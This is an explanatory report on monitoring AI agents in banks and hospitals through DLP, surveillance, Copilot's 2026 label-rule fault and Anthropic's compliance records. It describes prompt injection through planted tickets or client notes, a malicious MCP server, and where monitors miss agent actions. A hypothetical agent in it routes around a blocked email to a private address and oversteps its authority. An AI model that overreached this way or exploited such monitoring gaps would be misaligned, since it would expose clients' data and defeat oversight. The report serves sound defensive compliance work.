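# Monitoring AI agents in regulated firms through surveillance and data-loss prevention

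## What an AI agent does inside a firm, and where the firm's controls look

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, such as reading files or sending messages, to complete a task. Banks, brokers and hospitals have begun to give agents access to live client and patient data. These organisations must by law supervise their staff, keep records and protect confidential information, which they do partly through surveillance and data-loss prevention (DLP). Surveillance is a firm's systematic review of communications, trades and record access to find misconduct. DLP is software that recognises sensitive data and warns, blocks or records when it moves where it should not. Both predate agents, and firms designed them around people who type, talk, trade and click. An agent does much of its work in calls between programs, so a firm that wants to monitor it has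 to find out which of those calls pass through a control.

All the major US banks deploy AI agents for wealth management, payments and other functions, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a note for FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers, describes agents that write code, investigate fraud, monitor trading for manipulation, run business workflows and execute trades. Ruppert adds that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision relies on.

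### The agent loop

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a command (Florida Atlantic University, *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*). The harness is the software that gives the model tools, runs the actions the model specifies and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and agents that do office work use the same cycle.

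Take an invented case. An assistant at a brokerage opens an agent that the firm has approved and types "prepare the client review".

1. The harness builds a prompt. It joins the assistant's four words to standing instructions, details of the working environment and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts.
2. The model processes the prompt and returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here it returns a tool call: query the client database.
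3. The harness runs the query. Only now does anything happen in one of the firm's systems. The database returns names, account numbers and holdings, and the harness appends them to the prompt and runs the model again.
4. The model, with the client data now in its prompt, requests a function that writes a file. The harness saves the review and returns a confirmation.
5. The model requests the email function, with the file as the attachment and a private address as the recipient. The harness sends the message.
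6. The model makes no further tool call and returns a sentence to the assistant: the client review is ready. The loop ends.

The assistant's request didn't mention an email, and nobody at the firm yet knows where the private address came from.

An agent's final message is a poor record of what it did. Bolin notes that an agent's output includes whatever its tool calls change, and that an agent could make hundreds of calls in a single turn. The prompt is also a poor permanent record, because Codex doesn't keep all of it in readable form. The harness sends the whole history to the model each time, so the prompt keeps growing. Past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list in which an encrypted item represents the earlier conversation. A firm that wants the full session trace (the ordered record of messages, tool calls, results and approvals) has to save it as the events occur.

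Many tools come from outside the harness, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources. In Codex, the sandbox restricts the files and network connections a command can reach, but it covers only the built-in shell tool, so MCP tools have to enforce their own limits. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) observes that the protocol itself enforces neither authentication nor authorisation. The paper also notes that nobody can determine beforehand which tools an agent will call in which order, because the agent reacts to the data it meets during the task. A reviewer therefore cannot check an agent's sequence of actions in advance, as they could by reading a conventional program.

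### Four kinds of control

The approved-model list names the AI models and products that staff may use. A firm can back it with technical blocks. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* describes settings that detect restricted applications when they open protected files and that block uploads to web domains the firm has not allowed. This keeps client data away from products that nobody at the firm has vetted. But the firm approves an agent once, before any task begins, and every step of the client review then passes because the agent is on the list. Approval also covers less than it seems to, because the harness and its tools determine what an agent can do, and these can change later. Bolin mentions that MCP servers can change the tools they offer mid-conversation.

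A prompt-layer control checks the text sent to a model, or the text it returns, one message at a time. Microsoft offers one for its Copilot assistant. An administrator selts types of sensitive information, such as credit card, passport or social security numbers, or defines new ones. If a user's prompt contains any of them, Copilot doesn't answer or use the text in internal or external searches. A milder setting only stops it from searching the web. The check runs before any processing and, according to a Microsoft product announcement, works on unlabeled data. This control is well suited to cases such as an employee pasting a client's passport number into a chat to get help with a letter.

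The check covers only typed text, and Microsoft states that it cannot scan files uploaded with a prompt. A separate rule stops Copilot from using stored files and emails that carry chosen sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential" that other software should obey. Other prompt-layer controls look for harmful content instead of data types. Llama Guard, an open model from Meta, sorts text into hazard categories. *AgentTrust* (2026), which proposes a rival kind of checker for agent actions, argues that Llama Guard's verdict on a command to delete every file on a machine will depend on the surrounding words, when it should depend on the fact that nobody can undo the deletion. An instruction such as "Prepare the client review" contains no card number and fits no hazard category, so neither kind of control would be likely to flag it.

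DLP software examines the data itself. The methods described in Microsoft's documentation for Purview, its data-protection suite, are typical. The software searches for keywords and patterns, such as a run of digits in the format of a card number. It runs a validation function on the matches and checks for supporting evidence nearby, such as an expiry date. Machine-learning classifiers supplement these rules.

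A pattern matches anything formatted like an account number, so a firm that wants more exact matches can load its real account numbers. Microsoft's *Create and manage exact data match sensitive info types* describes a database of up to 100 million rows, which the firm can refresh daily as its clients change. Microsoft's *Hash and upload the sensitive information source table for exact data match* describes a tool that, before the upload, adds an extra value (a salt) to the data and converts the result into a code (a hash) that can't readily be reversed.

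Fingerprinting works on whole documents. The firm uploads a blank form, and Microsoft's software stores a hash of its word pattern and matches files made from the same form. The administrator sets how much of the text must agree, between 30 and 90 per cent. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more files. Microsoft says fingerprinting does not detect password-protected files, files that contain only images, or documents that lack some of the form's original text. An agent that writes the client review from scratch, instead of filling in the template as a clerk would, may therefore produce a file that does not match the fingerprint. Exact matching would still work if the new file kept the account numbers intact. A rule that relies on sensitivity labels would work only if the file had a label.

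The data movements that data-loss prevention (DLP) software can examine depend on where it runs. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* lists networks, endpoints such as laptops, and cloud services. Network inspection catches traffic at the firm's perimeter but, according to the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, misses encrypted uploads to cloud applications. On a laptop, DLP can track printing, pasting into a browser, uploading and copying to a USB stick. For a USB copy, Microsoft's record includes the user, the file, the target path and the application that made the copy. If the agent runs on a supplier's server, the file may never reach a laptop, in which case none of these events occurs. In the cloud, DLP works inside the mail system or file store.

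When the software finds a match, it can warn the user, block the transfer but let the user override the block by giving a written reason, block it outright, or quarantine a stored file. Microsoft's product also writes the activity to the audit log, a protected record of who or what did something, to which data, and when. The warning and the override are designed for a person at the screen, and an agent's harness has no such person unless the firm puts one there. Andrew Bales, an analyst at Gartner, described the older pattern behind DLP to IT Brew, in which users downloaded information and then shared it with someone outside. An agent can fetch information and send it in one task, without a user downloading anything.

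Surveillance focuses on conduct. Global Relay, a vendor of surveillance systems, describes the usual sequence for communications. The firm captures messages and calls, transcribes speech, filters out noise and detects risk, and staff then review and escalate what remains. Detection traditionally relies on a lexicon, a list of suspect words and phrases. RTInsights' *Using AI to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Compliance* criticizes lexicons for finding only the words on the list and generating many irrelevant alerts. Statistical models instead give each message a score. In an illustration from Smarsh, another vendor, a chat message scores 25 per cent for market manipulation and an email scores 85 per cent for a customer complaint, and the firm chooses which scores deserve attention. Trade surveillance has also moved toward statistical models. FINRA (2022) announced that it had shifted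 most of its own market-manipulation surveillance to deep learning.

Human review is the expensive part of monitoring. Global Relay's *State of AI in Surveillance Report 2025* (2025) notes that compliance teams must review every flagged message, so a monitor with a high false-positive rate, the share of harmless events it flags, requires more staff. One firm cut its alerts from about 900,000 to 16,000 by tuning a language model, according to the trade publisher A-Team Insight. This is an improvement only if the events no longer flagged were harmless, and the alert counts alone don't show whether they were.

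### The client review at each control

The table applies to a common arrangement in which the prompt filter covers typed text and final replies, DLP covers the firm's mail system and file storage, and surveillance covers archived email.

| Step | Approved-model list | Prompt filter | DLP | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant types "prepare the client review" | Agent is on the list | Four harmless words | No data has moved | Nothing, unless the firm archives prompts |
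| Agent queries the client database | No further check | Nothing: the query is a tool call | Usually nothing: the data stays inside the firm | Nothing, unless the firm also reviews the database's audit log |
| Agent writes the file | No further check | Nothing | A possible match on account numbers, template or label | Nothing |
| Agent emails the file to a private address | No further check | Nothing: the email is a tool call | Client data and an outside recipient together | A short, polite email from the assistant's account |
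| Agent reports that the review is ready | No further check | A harmless sentence | Nothing | Nothing, unless the firm archives replies |

The firm is most likely to catch the email, but whether it does depends on its DLP settings. One of Microsoft's examples of a DLP condition is 95 social security numbers in an email to a recipient outside the organisation. A threshold meant to catch bulk theft would let through a review of a single client, which contains one such number. If the agent uses an outside mail service, DLP in the firm's mail system cannot scan the message.

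### How misuse gets past the model list and the prompt filter

The harmful instruction may be in a document the agent reads, without any employee having typed it. Errico and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that opens a ticket in which a supposed customer asks it to help with debugging by collecting the company's logs, compressing them and uploading them to an outside address. The ticket's text reaches the agent as the result of a tool call, after the filter has passed the user's prompt, and the agent cannot reliably distinguish information about the task from instructions. At the brokerage, a line in a client's notes could have the same effect.

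Each step an agent takes may also be harmless alone. Assistants at a brokerage, for example, routinely look up clients, write reviews and send emails. Errico and colleagues cite the "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb that danger arises when one agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside. A check that examines single messages cannot detect this combination. Even a better-placed check can miss risks that develop across steps. *StepGuard* (2026) reports on a guard that inspects each tool call and its context before the harness runs it. Of the unsafe cases the guard missed, 17.5 per cent involved risk that built up over several steps.

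*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) argues that checking every tool call would slow long tasks too much, since these often involve dozens or hundreds of calls in series. Its guard collects the calls and results as they happen and judges them together just before the agent's final reply. This gives the guard context that a prompt filter lacks, but in the client review, its judgment would come after the email had gone out.

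Sometimes an action is harmful only because of its destination or purpose. Palo Alto Networks contrasts a sales representative who uploads a customer list to a personal Google Drive with an engineer who copies an internal manual to a team site, where the type of content may overlap but the risk differs. The distinction is harder to draw at a broker, because sending clients their reviews at private addresses is ordinary business. The email to the wrong mailbox differs from a proper one only in who owns the mailbox, so a control would have to compare the recipient with the client's record. Purpose is even harder to check than destination. Among the unsafe cases that StepGuard's guard let through, the largest group, at 19.8 per cent, was missed malicious intent, while 43.6 per cent of its false alarms concerned harmless use of sensitive tools.

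Finally, an action may leave no prose for a language filter to judge. When an agent opens a folder to outsiders or deletes a record by its number, the tool call contains just a command and an identifier. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks tool calls against formal rules, has a related limit. Of the calls it stopped in a set of simulated attacks, 13 per cent were stopped because they used tools whose effect it could not model, such as general shell commands. The harmful act can also happen outside the agent. Errico and colleagues mention an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that silently copied every outgoing message to attackers. An agent's own tool call would have shown only the intended recipient.

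### Staff, outsiders and the agent itself

The private address in the client review has three possible explanations, and the firm would need to respond to each of them differently.

The assistant may have wanted the data. Codex takes standing instructions from settings files as well as from the chat. If the firm's agent uses a similar harness, the assistant could have added a line weeks earlier telling it to send finished work to a home address. The evidence would then be in what the employee wrote, including the settings file, the prompt history and perhaps older emails to the same address. Surveillance and DLP teams are familiar with such cases because staff leaked client lists long before agents existed.

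An outsider may have planted the instruction or tampered with a tool. If the instruction was planted, the session trace contains it inside a tool result, and the calls that follow have little to do with what the assistant asked for. If the email server was compromised, the harness's record looks normal, and only the mail system's own log could show a discrepancy. Errico and colleagues warn that logging may miss attacks that resemble legitimate use.

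Alternatively, nobody may have meant any harm. The firm's mail system might have refused a large attachment, and the agent might then have tried the assistant's private address, which it had found in an old thread. Errico and colleagues use the term inadvertent adversary for an agent that issues well-formed calls and follows the available policies, but whose actions together result in a disclosure. Such an agent may try another path when the first is blocked. Ruppert lists agents acting beyond the user's intended scope and authority as a risk for broker-dealers.

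The calls that LEANGUARD stopped in simulated customer-service tasks illustrate this overreach. It stopped 572 for lack of authority. Of these, 338 would have changed something without the customer's confirmation and 268 would have touched a resource the customer did not own; some would have done both. It stopped another 411 because they came at the wrong time, mostly before the agent had authenticated the customer or read the relevant record. These counts show which errors were most common, but not how often an agent makes them. In a session trace, overreach like that at the brokerage would appear as a refusal followed by a workaround, with no instruction to attempt one.

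All three explanations can produce the same DLP event, which lists a user account, a file with client data and a private address. Copilot runs each prompt in the security context of the user who started it. If the brokerage's agent works the same way, the account in that event is the assistant's. An investigator with no other evidence will start by questioning the assistant, who under two of the three explanations only asked for a client review.

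## Microsoft 365 Copilot: confidential emails summarised despite a DLP rule

In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot led Copilot Chat, the assistant that answers questions from a user's work files and emails, to summarise messages labelled "Confidential" although customers had set DLP rules to exclude them. These customers had a control at the right step, but the product did not apply it, whereas client data gets out at the brokerage because several of the agent's steps pass no effective control. The Copilot case is also simpler than the client review because Copilot Chat only returned text to the user. But an agent that searches a mailbox before it acts relies on the same kind of exclusion.

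### From the first reports to the fix

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft acknowledged it on 3 February in service advisory CW1226324, attributing it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. The fault does not appear to have affected other folders. Microsoft did not specify the error, according to Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026).

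Microsoft began the repair quickly but took weeks to finish it. According to a log of its alerts seen by The Stack, a technology news site, the company identified the code issue and started to deploy a patch within three hours of first logging the problem. The patch was still rolling out a week later. On 18 February Microsoft was contacting a subset of the affected users, and on 19 February it was still waiting for the fix to reach the remaining customers. It expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February.

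It is less certain when the fault began. Microsoft's later alerts dated it to 21 January, but The Stack could not establish whether a faulty update went out that day or users first complained then. Office365ITPros suggests the error may always have been there. Microsoft had scheduled general release of the labelled-email rule for late August to late September 2025. If the error was in the original code, some customers went about four months without protection they believed they had.

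Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations the fault affected, according to Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*. The company classed it as an advisory, which usually signals limited scope.

Customers could easily miss the warning. The first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which reads like a complaint about the quality of summaries. The Stack reports that the alert went largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer wrote about it two weeks later. The specialist who wrote the Office365ITPros article learned of the problem from a reader's comment, although their organisation was on the affected list.

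A notice also appeared on an IT support dashboard of NHS England, part of the UK's National Health Service. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that the NHS told the BBC that the drafts and sent emails remained accessible only to their authors and that the fault had not exposed patient data. The NHS's *M365 Copilot Technical Readiness Guide* for local administrators, last reviewed some months earlier, in September 2025, states that Copilot cannot access any content labelled "Official Sensitive", a label for personal and other data that staff may share only for a specific business need.

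### Why a correct rule had no effect

To answer a question about a user's work, Copilot Chat first retrieves items that seem relevant, and the model then writes an answer from them. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, explains that a DLP rule governs whether the model may process an item the user is allowed to open, and does not change the user's permissions.

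A label and a DLP rule protect an email only if Microsoft's software reads the label, looks up the rule and leaves the content out before it reaches the model. In early 2026 the software failed to do this for two folders. The firm had approved the model, the user had typed an ordinary question, and the administrator had configured the rule correctly, yet the answer contained protected text.

Copilot's treatment of Office files depends on a similar lookup. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, a notice to customers, describes how a component called AugLoop found a file's label by querying another Microsoft service with the file's address in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's shared and personal cloud stores. A file on a laptop's own disk has no such address, so AugLoop could not find its label and the DLP rule did not apply. Microsoft's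 fix was to have the Office application pass the label to AugLoop directly, which extends the rule to files stored anywhere.

Encryption depends less on this chain. Copilot can work with an encrypted item only if the label grants the rights to view it and to extract its text, so a firm can encrypt a file and withhold the extraction right. Bertram reports that this blocks summaries everywhere, including places a DLP rule does not cover, but it also stops users from copying text from the file. A stricter option, Double Key Encryption, leaves one of two keys with the customer, so Microsoft cannot decrypt the content alone. The customer has to run its own key service and cannot use Copilot on those files. Few firms would accept that for everyday email.

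For everything else, the customer has to trust the supplier's code. In *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*, a Microsoft forum post, Banerjee (2026) asked how vulnerable the existing protections were. Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, replied that nothing can protect a customer's data from changes in the provider's code. He considered this inherent in online software that many customers share, and suggested that worried customers look into managing their own encryption keys.

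### What Purview's rules cover

Purview requires separate rules for typed prompts and labelled content, though an administrator can put both in one policy. The rule for labelled content applies to files and emails that Copilot would otherwise use in an answer. Microsoft warns that a policy change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

The label rule keeps an item's content out of the answer, but the item can still appear among the citations, and some titles are themselves confidential. For example, an employee who asks about staffing might get no summary of a confidential plan but still see a file called "Branch closures, March".

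Microsoft says the label rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025, so Copilot can still use a broker's older client emails even if staff labelled them. The NHS guide tells staff who email an "Official Sensitive" document to put the same label on the email, because otherwise Copilot may be able to read the attachment. Bertram notes that a firm on Microsoft's cheaper E3 licence needs an add-on to run the rule, even if it already pays for Copilot.

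Unlabelled files are another gap. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to close part of it for Copilot Cowork, its agent for longer office tasks. The new control would exclude items that Microsoft's software has already classified as sensitive, and Microsoft estimates a release in January 2027. The firm would then depend on the classifier to identify sensitive items and on Cowork to exclude them.

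Even a label with its own blocking setting can act differently between applications. One such setting stops Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook from sending a document's content to Microsoft for analysis, which disables Copilot in those programs. According to Microsoft's documentation, as Bertram quotes it, the content remains available to Copilot in Teams and in Copilot Chat. Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, found in a test that Copilot Chat cited such a document but could not summarise it. The setting also interferes with automatic labelling and with the DLP warnings that users see in those four Office applications.

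Microsoft extends both the prompt rule and the label rule to the prebuilt agents in Copilot. Agents that a firm builds itself in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool, have a different control, a data policy on connectors, which are links to services such as databases, mail systems or social networks. The administrator sorts connectors into business, non-business and blocked groups, and an agent cannot combine a business connector with a non-business one. This policy governs connections to services, whereas the label rule governs which documents Copilot can use.

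At the brokerage, a connector policy could stop an agent from combining the client database with an unapproved outside mail service. But the firm would probably put the database and its own mail system in the business group, and the policy would then not stop the client review from going to a private address. The policy also does not distinguish a public brochure from a confidential file in the same store. Firms need label rules for that, and Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* warns that without them Copilot and agents process every document the user can open. An NHS policy for custom agents also relies on labels. An agent connected to a document library can query any file its user has permission to read unless it is labelled "Official Sensitive", so the policy requires staff to apply that label.

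None of these label rules deals with hostile content from outside. *Microsoft Copilot Security Failure* (2026) counts the January fault as Copilot's second security failure in eight months. The first was EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let outside content cause a leak without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed that flaw and has since developed a DLP rule that stops Copilot from processing emails from external senders. It scheduled a preview of the rule for June 2026 and has moved the general release to June 2027. A broker that turned the rule on would lose Copilot's help with most client email.

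### Which checks would have caught the fault

The approved-model list would not have revealed the problem, because Copilot was on it. A prompt filter would have passed a question such as "what did we decide about the merger?", and Purview's version was still in preview at the time, with general release planned for late March 2026 (Microsoft, 2025). An auditor who reviewed the DLP settings would have found a correct rule. The mail system's DLP software had nothing to inspect because no email left the firm. Purview can raise an alert when a Copilot rule matches, but if the software never applied the rule to those two folders, there was probably no match to report. An administrator who saw no alerts would have thought that staff were behaving well.

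A planted test email would have exposed the fault. The Office365ITPros writer sent an email about a made-up "Project Bunny", labelled it "Confidential" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The fix had already reached the writer's organisation by then. The same test in late January should have produced a summary, because sent messages are stored in Sent Items, one of the two affected folders.

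To use this as a routine control, a firm would plant a labelled message in every folder and a labelled file in every type of store, each with an invented detail that appears nowhere else. A script would ask Copilot the same questions every day and raise an alert if an answer contained an invented detail. Bertram also recommends recording Copilot's answer before the rule takes effect, because without that baseline a refusal might only mean that the search failed to find the file. The firm has to repeat the test because the supplier can change the code at any time. The test covers only the places where the firm has planted something, so a test message in the inbox alone would have passed throughout the weeks of the fault.

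According to Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Cowork, the audit log captures prompts, responses, and references to the files accessed, along with their sensitivity labels. If Copilot Chat's records hold the same details for emails, a firm could also search them for items whose labels should have kept them out of answers. Underhill advises firms to send Copilot's logs to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which gathers logs from across a firm and raises alerts. The search would add some harmless alerts to review, because an item that Copilot correctly excluded can still appear as a citation. Someone would have to read the answer to see whether it contains protected content. The person who wrote the rule may not be able to do this, because the role that Microsoft provides for editing Copilot's DLP policies does not include access to prompts or responses.

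A scan of Copilot's answers would have caught only some cases. Exact matching could find a client's account number repeated in a summary. But a summary that said the board had agreed to sell a subsidiary would contain no number to match, and a document fingerprint would probably miss it too because Copilot had reworded the email. The access record is more useful here because it links the answer to the labelled source, however the answer is worded.

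### Did it matter if users saw only their own mail?

Microsoft said in its defence that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". In its full statement, which The Stack printed, Microsoft described the messages as ones the user had written and said that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". The NHS gave much the same answer.

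Microsoft's claim that nobody gained access to emails they couldn't already read is plausible. Copilot searches with the user's own permissions, and no report has identified a person who saw someone else's confidential email through this fault. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that the sent threads presumably included incoming messages, so Copilot was probably summarising other people's words too, but the user had already received those messages. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), lists the fault as having caused direct harm through "unauthorized access to private emails". The entry is weak evidence because an AI system generated its explanation, which doesn't address Microsoft's claim.

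The defence overlooks the rule's purpose, which was to keep the content out of AI processing, not to hide emails from their authors. During the fault Copilot processed that content anyway, so the policies were "intact" only in the sense that nobody had changed the settings. Microsoft itself said that Copilot should exclude protected content. If a bank had promised a client that no AI system would handle the papers on a takeover, it would have broken that promise as soon as Copilot summarised the first email, even if the banker who wrote the email was the only person to read the summary.

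A summary can also reach more people than the original email. A manager might ask Copilot for a project update and paste the answer into a note for the whole department, without noticing that one sentence came from a confidential draft. The pasted text may not carry the email's label, so a later DLP check that relies on labels could miss it. Nobody has reported such a case from early 2026, but Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside customers' organisations or left them.

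One purpose of these rules, according to Microsoft's guidance, is to stop an intruder with a stolen account from using Copilot to find the most sensitive material. During the fault, the rules would not have prevented this for sent mail and drafts. The intruder could have opened those folders anyway, so Copilot would mainly have saved them time.

The defence assumes that the answer goes back to the person who asked, as it did in Copilot Chat, so it is much weaker once an AI tool can act. The brokerage's agent also works with its user's permissions, but it can send what it finds to someone else. If its search of the assistant's mailbox returned a confidential draft that a rule should have excluded, the draft's contents could end up in the client review and reach a recipient who, unlike the assistant, might have no right to read them.

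## Claude Cowork and Claude Code: approved agents and the missing compliance record

Early business customers of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work from the AI company Anthropic, had no central compliance record of what the agent did. This was a more basic problem than that of the Copilot customers, who had a DLP rule that their supplier's software failed to apply. A firm could approve Cowork and let staff use it on client files, but the feed that sent their ordinary Claude chats to the compliance department left Cowork out. Anthropic closed most of this gap in August 2026 for both Cowork and its coding agent, Claude Code.

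### From preview to coverage

Anthropic's *Release notes* date the first preview of Cowork to 12 January 2026. It ran in an isolated virtual machine on the user's Mac, with access to local files and MCP tools. It was available first to individual subscribers, and by mid-February an Enterprise seat included it.

Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026), as archived on 27 March, stated that audit logs, data exports and the Compliance API did not capture Cowork activity. Customers' software uses the Compliance API to retrieve records of how staff use Claude. Anthropic told organisations that needed audit trails for compliance, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads". But Cowork was on by default, and an owner could switch it off only for everyone at once. Conversation history stayed on users' computers, where administrators could not manage or export it centrally.

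*Claude Cowork*, a Syracuse University note on the product's security, called the missing record the most critical concern. The university would have had no central view of the files Cowork opened or the actions it took.

MintMCP's *Claude Cowork Audit Logging Gap* (2026) described the exclusion as an architectural limitation, but the later fix suggests that it was not. MintMCP sells a gateway that logs agents' tool calls, so it had an interest in the gap looking permanent. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the company now records each session on its own servers as the agent's requests arrive, and installs nothing on the user's machine. Those requests already had to reach Anthropic's servers because the model runs there.

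Cowork left preview on 9 April, and that day Anthropic gave Enterprise administrators a way to enable it only for chosen teams, so a broker could at least keep it away from regulated work. A legal-technology digest, eva's *Anthropic's own docs say don't use Cowork for regulated workloads* (2026), reported on 17 May that Anthropic's support pages still contained the exclusion.

On 7 July Anthropic began extending Cowork to the web and mobile phones. It also added tools to its Microsoft 365 connector that let Claude send email if a customer's administrators enabled them. Claude could therefore send a client's review from the firm's mail system about a month before the Compliance API could return a Cowork session.

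According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the Compliance API began returning Cowork sessions from the web and mobile apps on 3 August, and sessions of Cowork and Claude Code on users' own machines on 11 August. Both additions were in beta until 26 August. Coverage of Cowork's desktop version came seven months after its first preview and four months after its general release.

### What each record contains

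An Enterprise customer can now draw on four kinds of record.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity feed | Logins, settings changes, file uploads, creation of chats | Text of prompts and replies | Six years |
| Chat content | Prompts, replies, uploaded files, projects | Cowork and Claude Code sessions | The firm's own setting; indefinite by default |
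| Telemetry | Tool calls, approvals, errors, cost, paths of connected folders | By default, prompts, replies and tool arguments | As long as the firm stores it |
| Session transcripts | Prompts, replies, tool calls with arguments, text that tools returned | The model's reasoning, standing instructions from the harness, images, PDFs | Six years by default for sessions on users' machines; no default period for cloud sessions |

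The activity feed can show that an assistant logged in and uploaded a file, but not what the assistant asked for. Firms that build their own agents on Anthropic's developer platform get only this kind of record. Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API*, which announced the feed for that platform on 30 March, states that the feed does not log interactions with the model. A bank that builds its own agent therefore has to save the prompts and tool calls itself.

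While Cowork had no compliance record, Anthropic offered telemetry as a substitute. It uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending events from running software to a collector that the customer operates. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that all events following from one prompt share an identifier, so an analyst can reconstruct the sequence. The events also record whether the user approved each action, rejected it, or had already given permission for it to run automatically.

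In March Anthropic warned that telemetry did not replace audit logging for compliance purposes. One weakness is that Cowork by default sends telemetry events from the user's device over that device's network connection, whereas Anthropic's servers create the transcripts. An employee who can tamper with the laptop may therefore be able to interrupt the telemetry.

The content of the telemetry has also changed between versions. Niemi, writing for the search and security company Elastic, reported that Cowork's events included full details automatically. Anthropic confirms that some older versions sent prompts, replies and tool inputs unless an administrator prevented it. Current versions send only metadata unless the firm sets a policy on each device. A firm that built its alerts on the text of prompts could therefore lose that text, with no error, when its laptops update.

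Session transcripts are the fullest record of what the agent read and requested. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample transcript in which a user asks Claude to fix a failing test. Claude calls a tool to read the test file and replies that it has updated the test, but the sample contains no tool call that edits the file. Anthropic presumably shortened the sample, but a reviewer who found a transcript like this in practice would have to inspect the file to learn whether it had changed.

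Anthropic makes the same point in general terms. The transcripts contain what users asked Claude to do and what it returned, but not activity on the device that never reaches Anthropic's servers. They also have no separate field for approvals, which are in the telemetry. A firm needs both the transcripts and the telemetry to assemble a full session trace.

### The position in November 2026

As of 13 November 2026, the Compliance API returns sessions from Cowork on desktop, web and mobile, and from Claude Code on users' machines. It also covers add-ins for Microsoft and Google office software, a Chrome extension, the Claude Science desktop app, and Claude Tag, an agent that staff call on in Slack. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* describes the Google, Chrome and Claude Science coverage as beta.

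Several routes still leave no session transcript there:

- Claude Code sessions in which the user signs in with a developer's API key, or reaches the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.
- Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, including scheduled ones.
- Sessions on users' machines under zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic does not keep the content.
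- Sessions on users' machines from products other than Cowork and Claude Code, if the organisation has turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US law on health information.

The first of these routes is the easiest to overlook. A bank's developer can switch from a recorded session to an unrecorded one by changing how they sign in, without changing the program or model. An approved-model list that includes "Claude Code" without specifying a sign-in method permits both. The firm would have to approve a particular sign-in method and block the others, or find another source of records for them.

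Hospitals have less time to export transcripts than other customers. With the HIPAA settings on, Anthropic keeps transcripts from users' machines for at most 30 days, even if the hospital has chosen a longer period. An investigator who learns of a problem six weeks after a session will find the transcript only if the hospital has already exported it.

Telemetry is available on both the Team and Enterprise plans, but only Enterprise customers can retrieve session transcripts. A small investment adviser that approved Cowork on a Team plan would therefore not have access to them. According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, public-sector organisations on Enterprise plans could not use the Compliance API in late May, though this may have changed.

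### Why recording has to start before use

Anthropic starts recording the activity feed, and sessions on users' machines, only after the customer's primary owner enables the Compliance API. It does not add earlier activity. A session that ended before then never appears in the list, and one already in progress appears to have started at its first recorded request. Turning the API off later creates another gap in the record.

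Anthropic stores chats whether or not the Compliance API is on. This may explain why the security company Forcepoint can promise to import historical activity when a customer connects its product, but such an import cannot recover desktop Cowork sessions from before recording began.

For those months, the remaining evidence may be on employees' computers. Cowork stored its early history there, and Claude Code keeps plain-text transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days by default, though the user can change that period. If the brokerage's client review had gone wrong in March, an investigator would have had to collect the assistant's laptop quickly. Until then, the assistant, who might have been at fault, would have controlled the main copy of the evidence.

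In its training course for administrators, Anthropic recommends setting up the record before members get access. It also recommends naming the person who will read it, because "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control".

In the same Anthropic course, which follows a fictional company called Pluto, the owner sends the record to an existing security review, so Claude becomes one more source for the reviewer.

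### One session in three systems

Suppose the brokerage's assistant asks for the client review in Cowork on a laptop, with the client database and the mail system connected through MCP. Within minutes, the firm can retrieve a transcript of each step of the task, including the client data that the database returned and the private address in the call to the mail tool.

Session records go to the SIEM first. The firm's software regularly requests a list of sessions active since its last check, then fetches their transcripts. Anthropic advises that each request cover a period starting a few minutes before the previous check began. Without that overlap, the software can permanently miss a session whose last call Anthropic had not yet indexed at the previous check. The transcript identifies the assistant only by an ID, so the software takes the email address from the session list.

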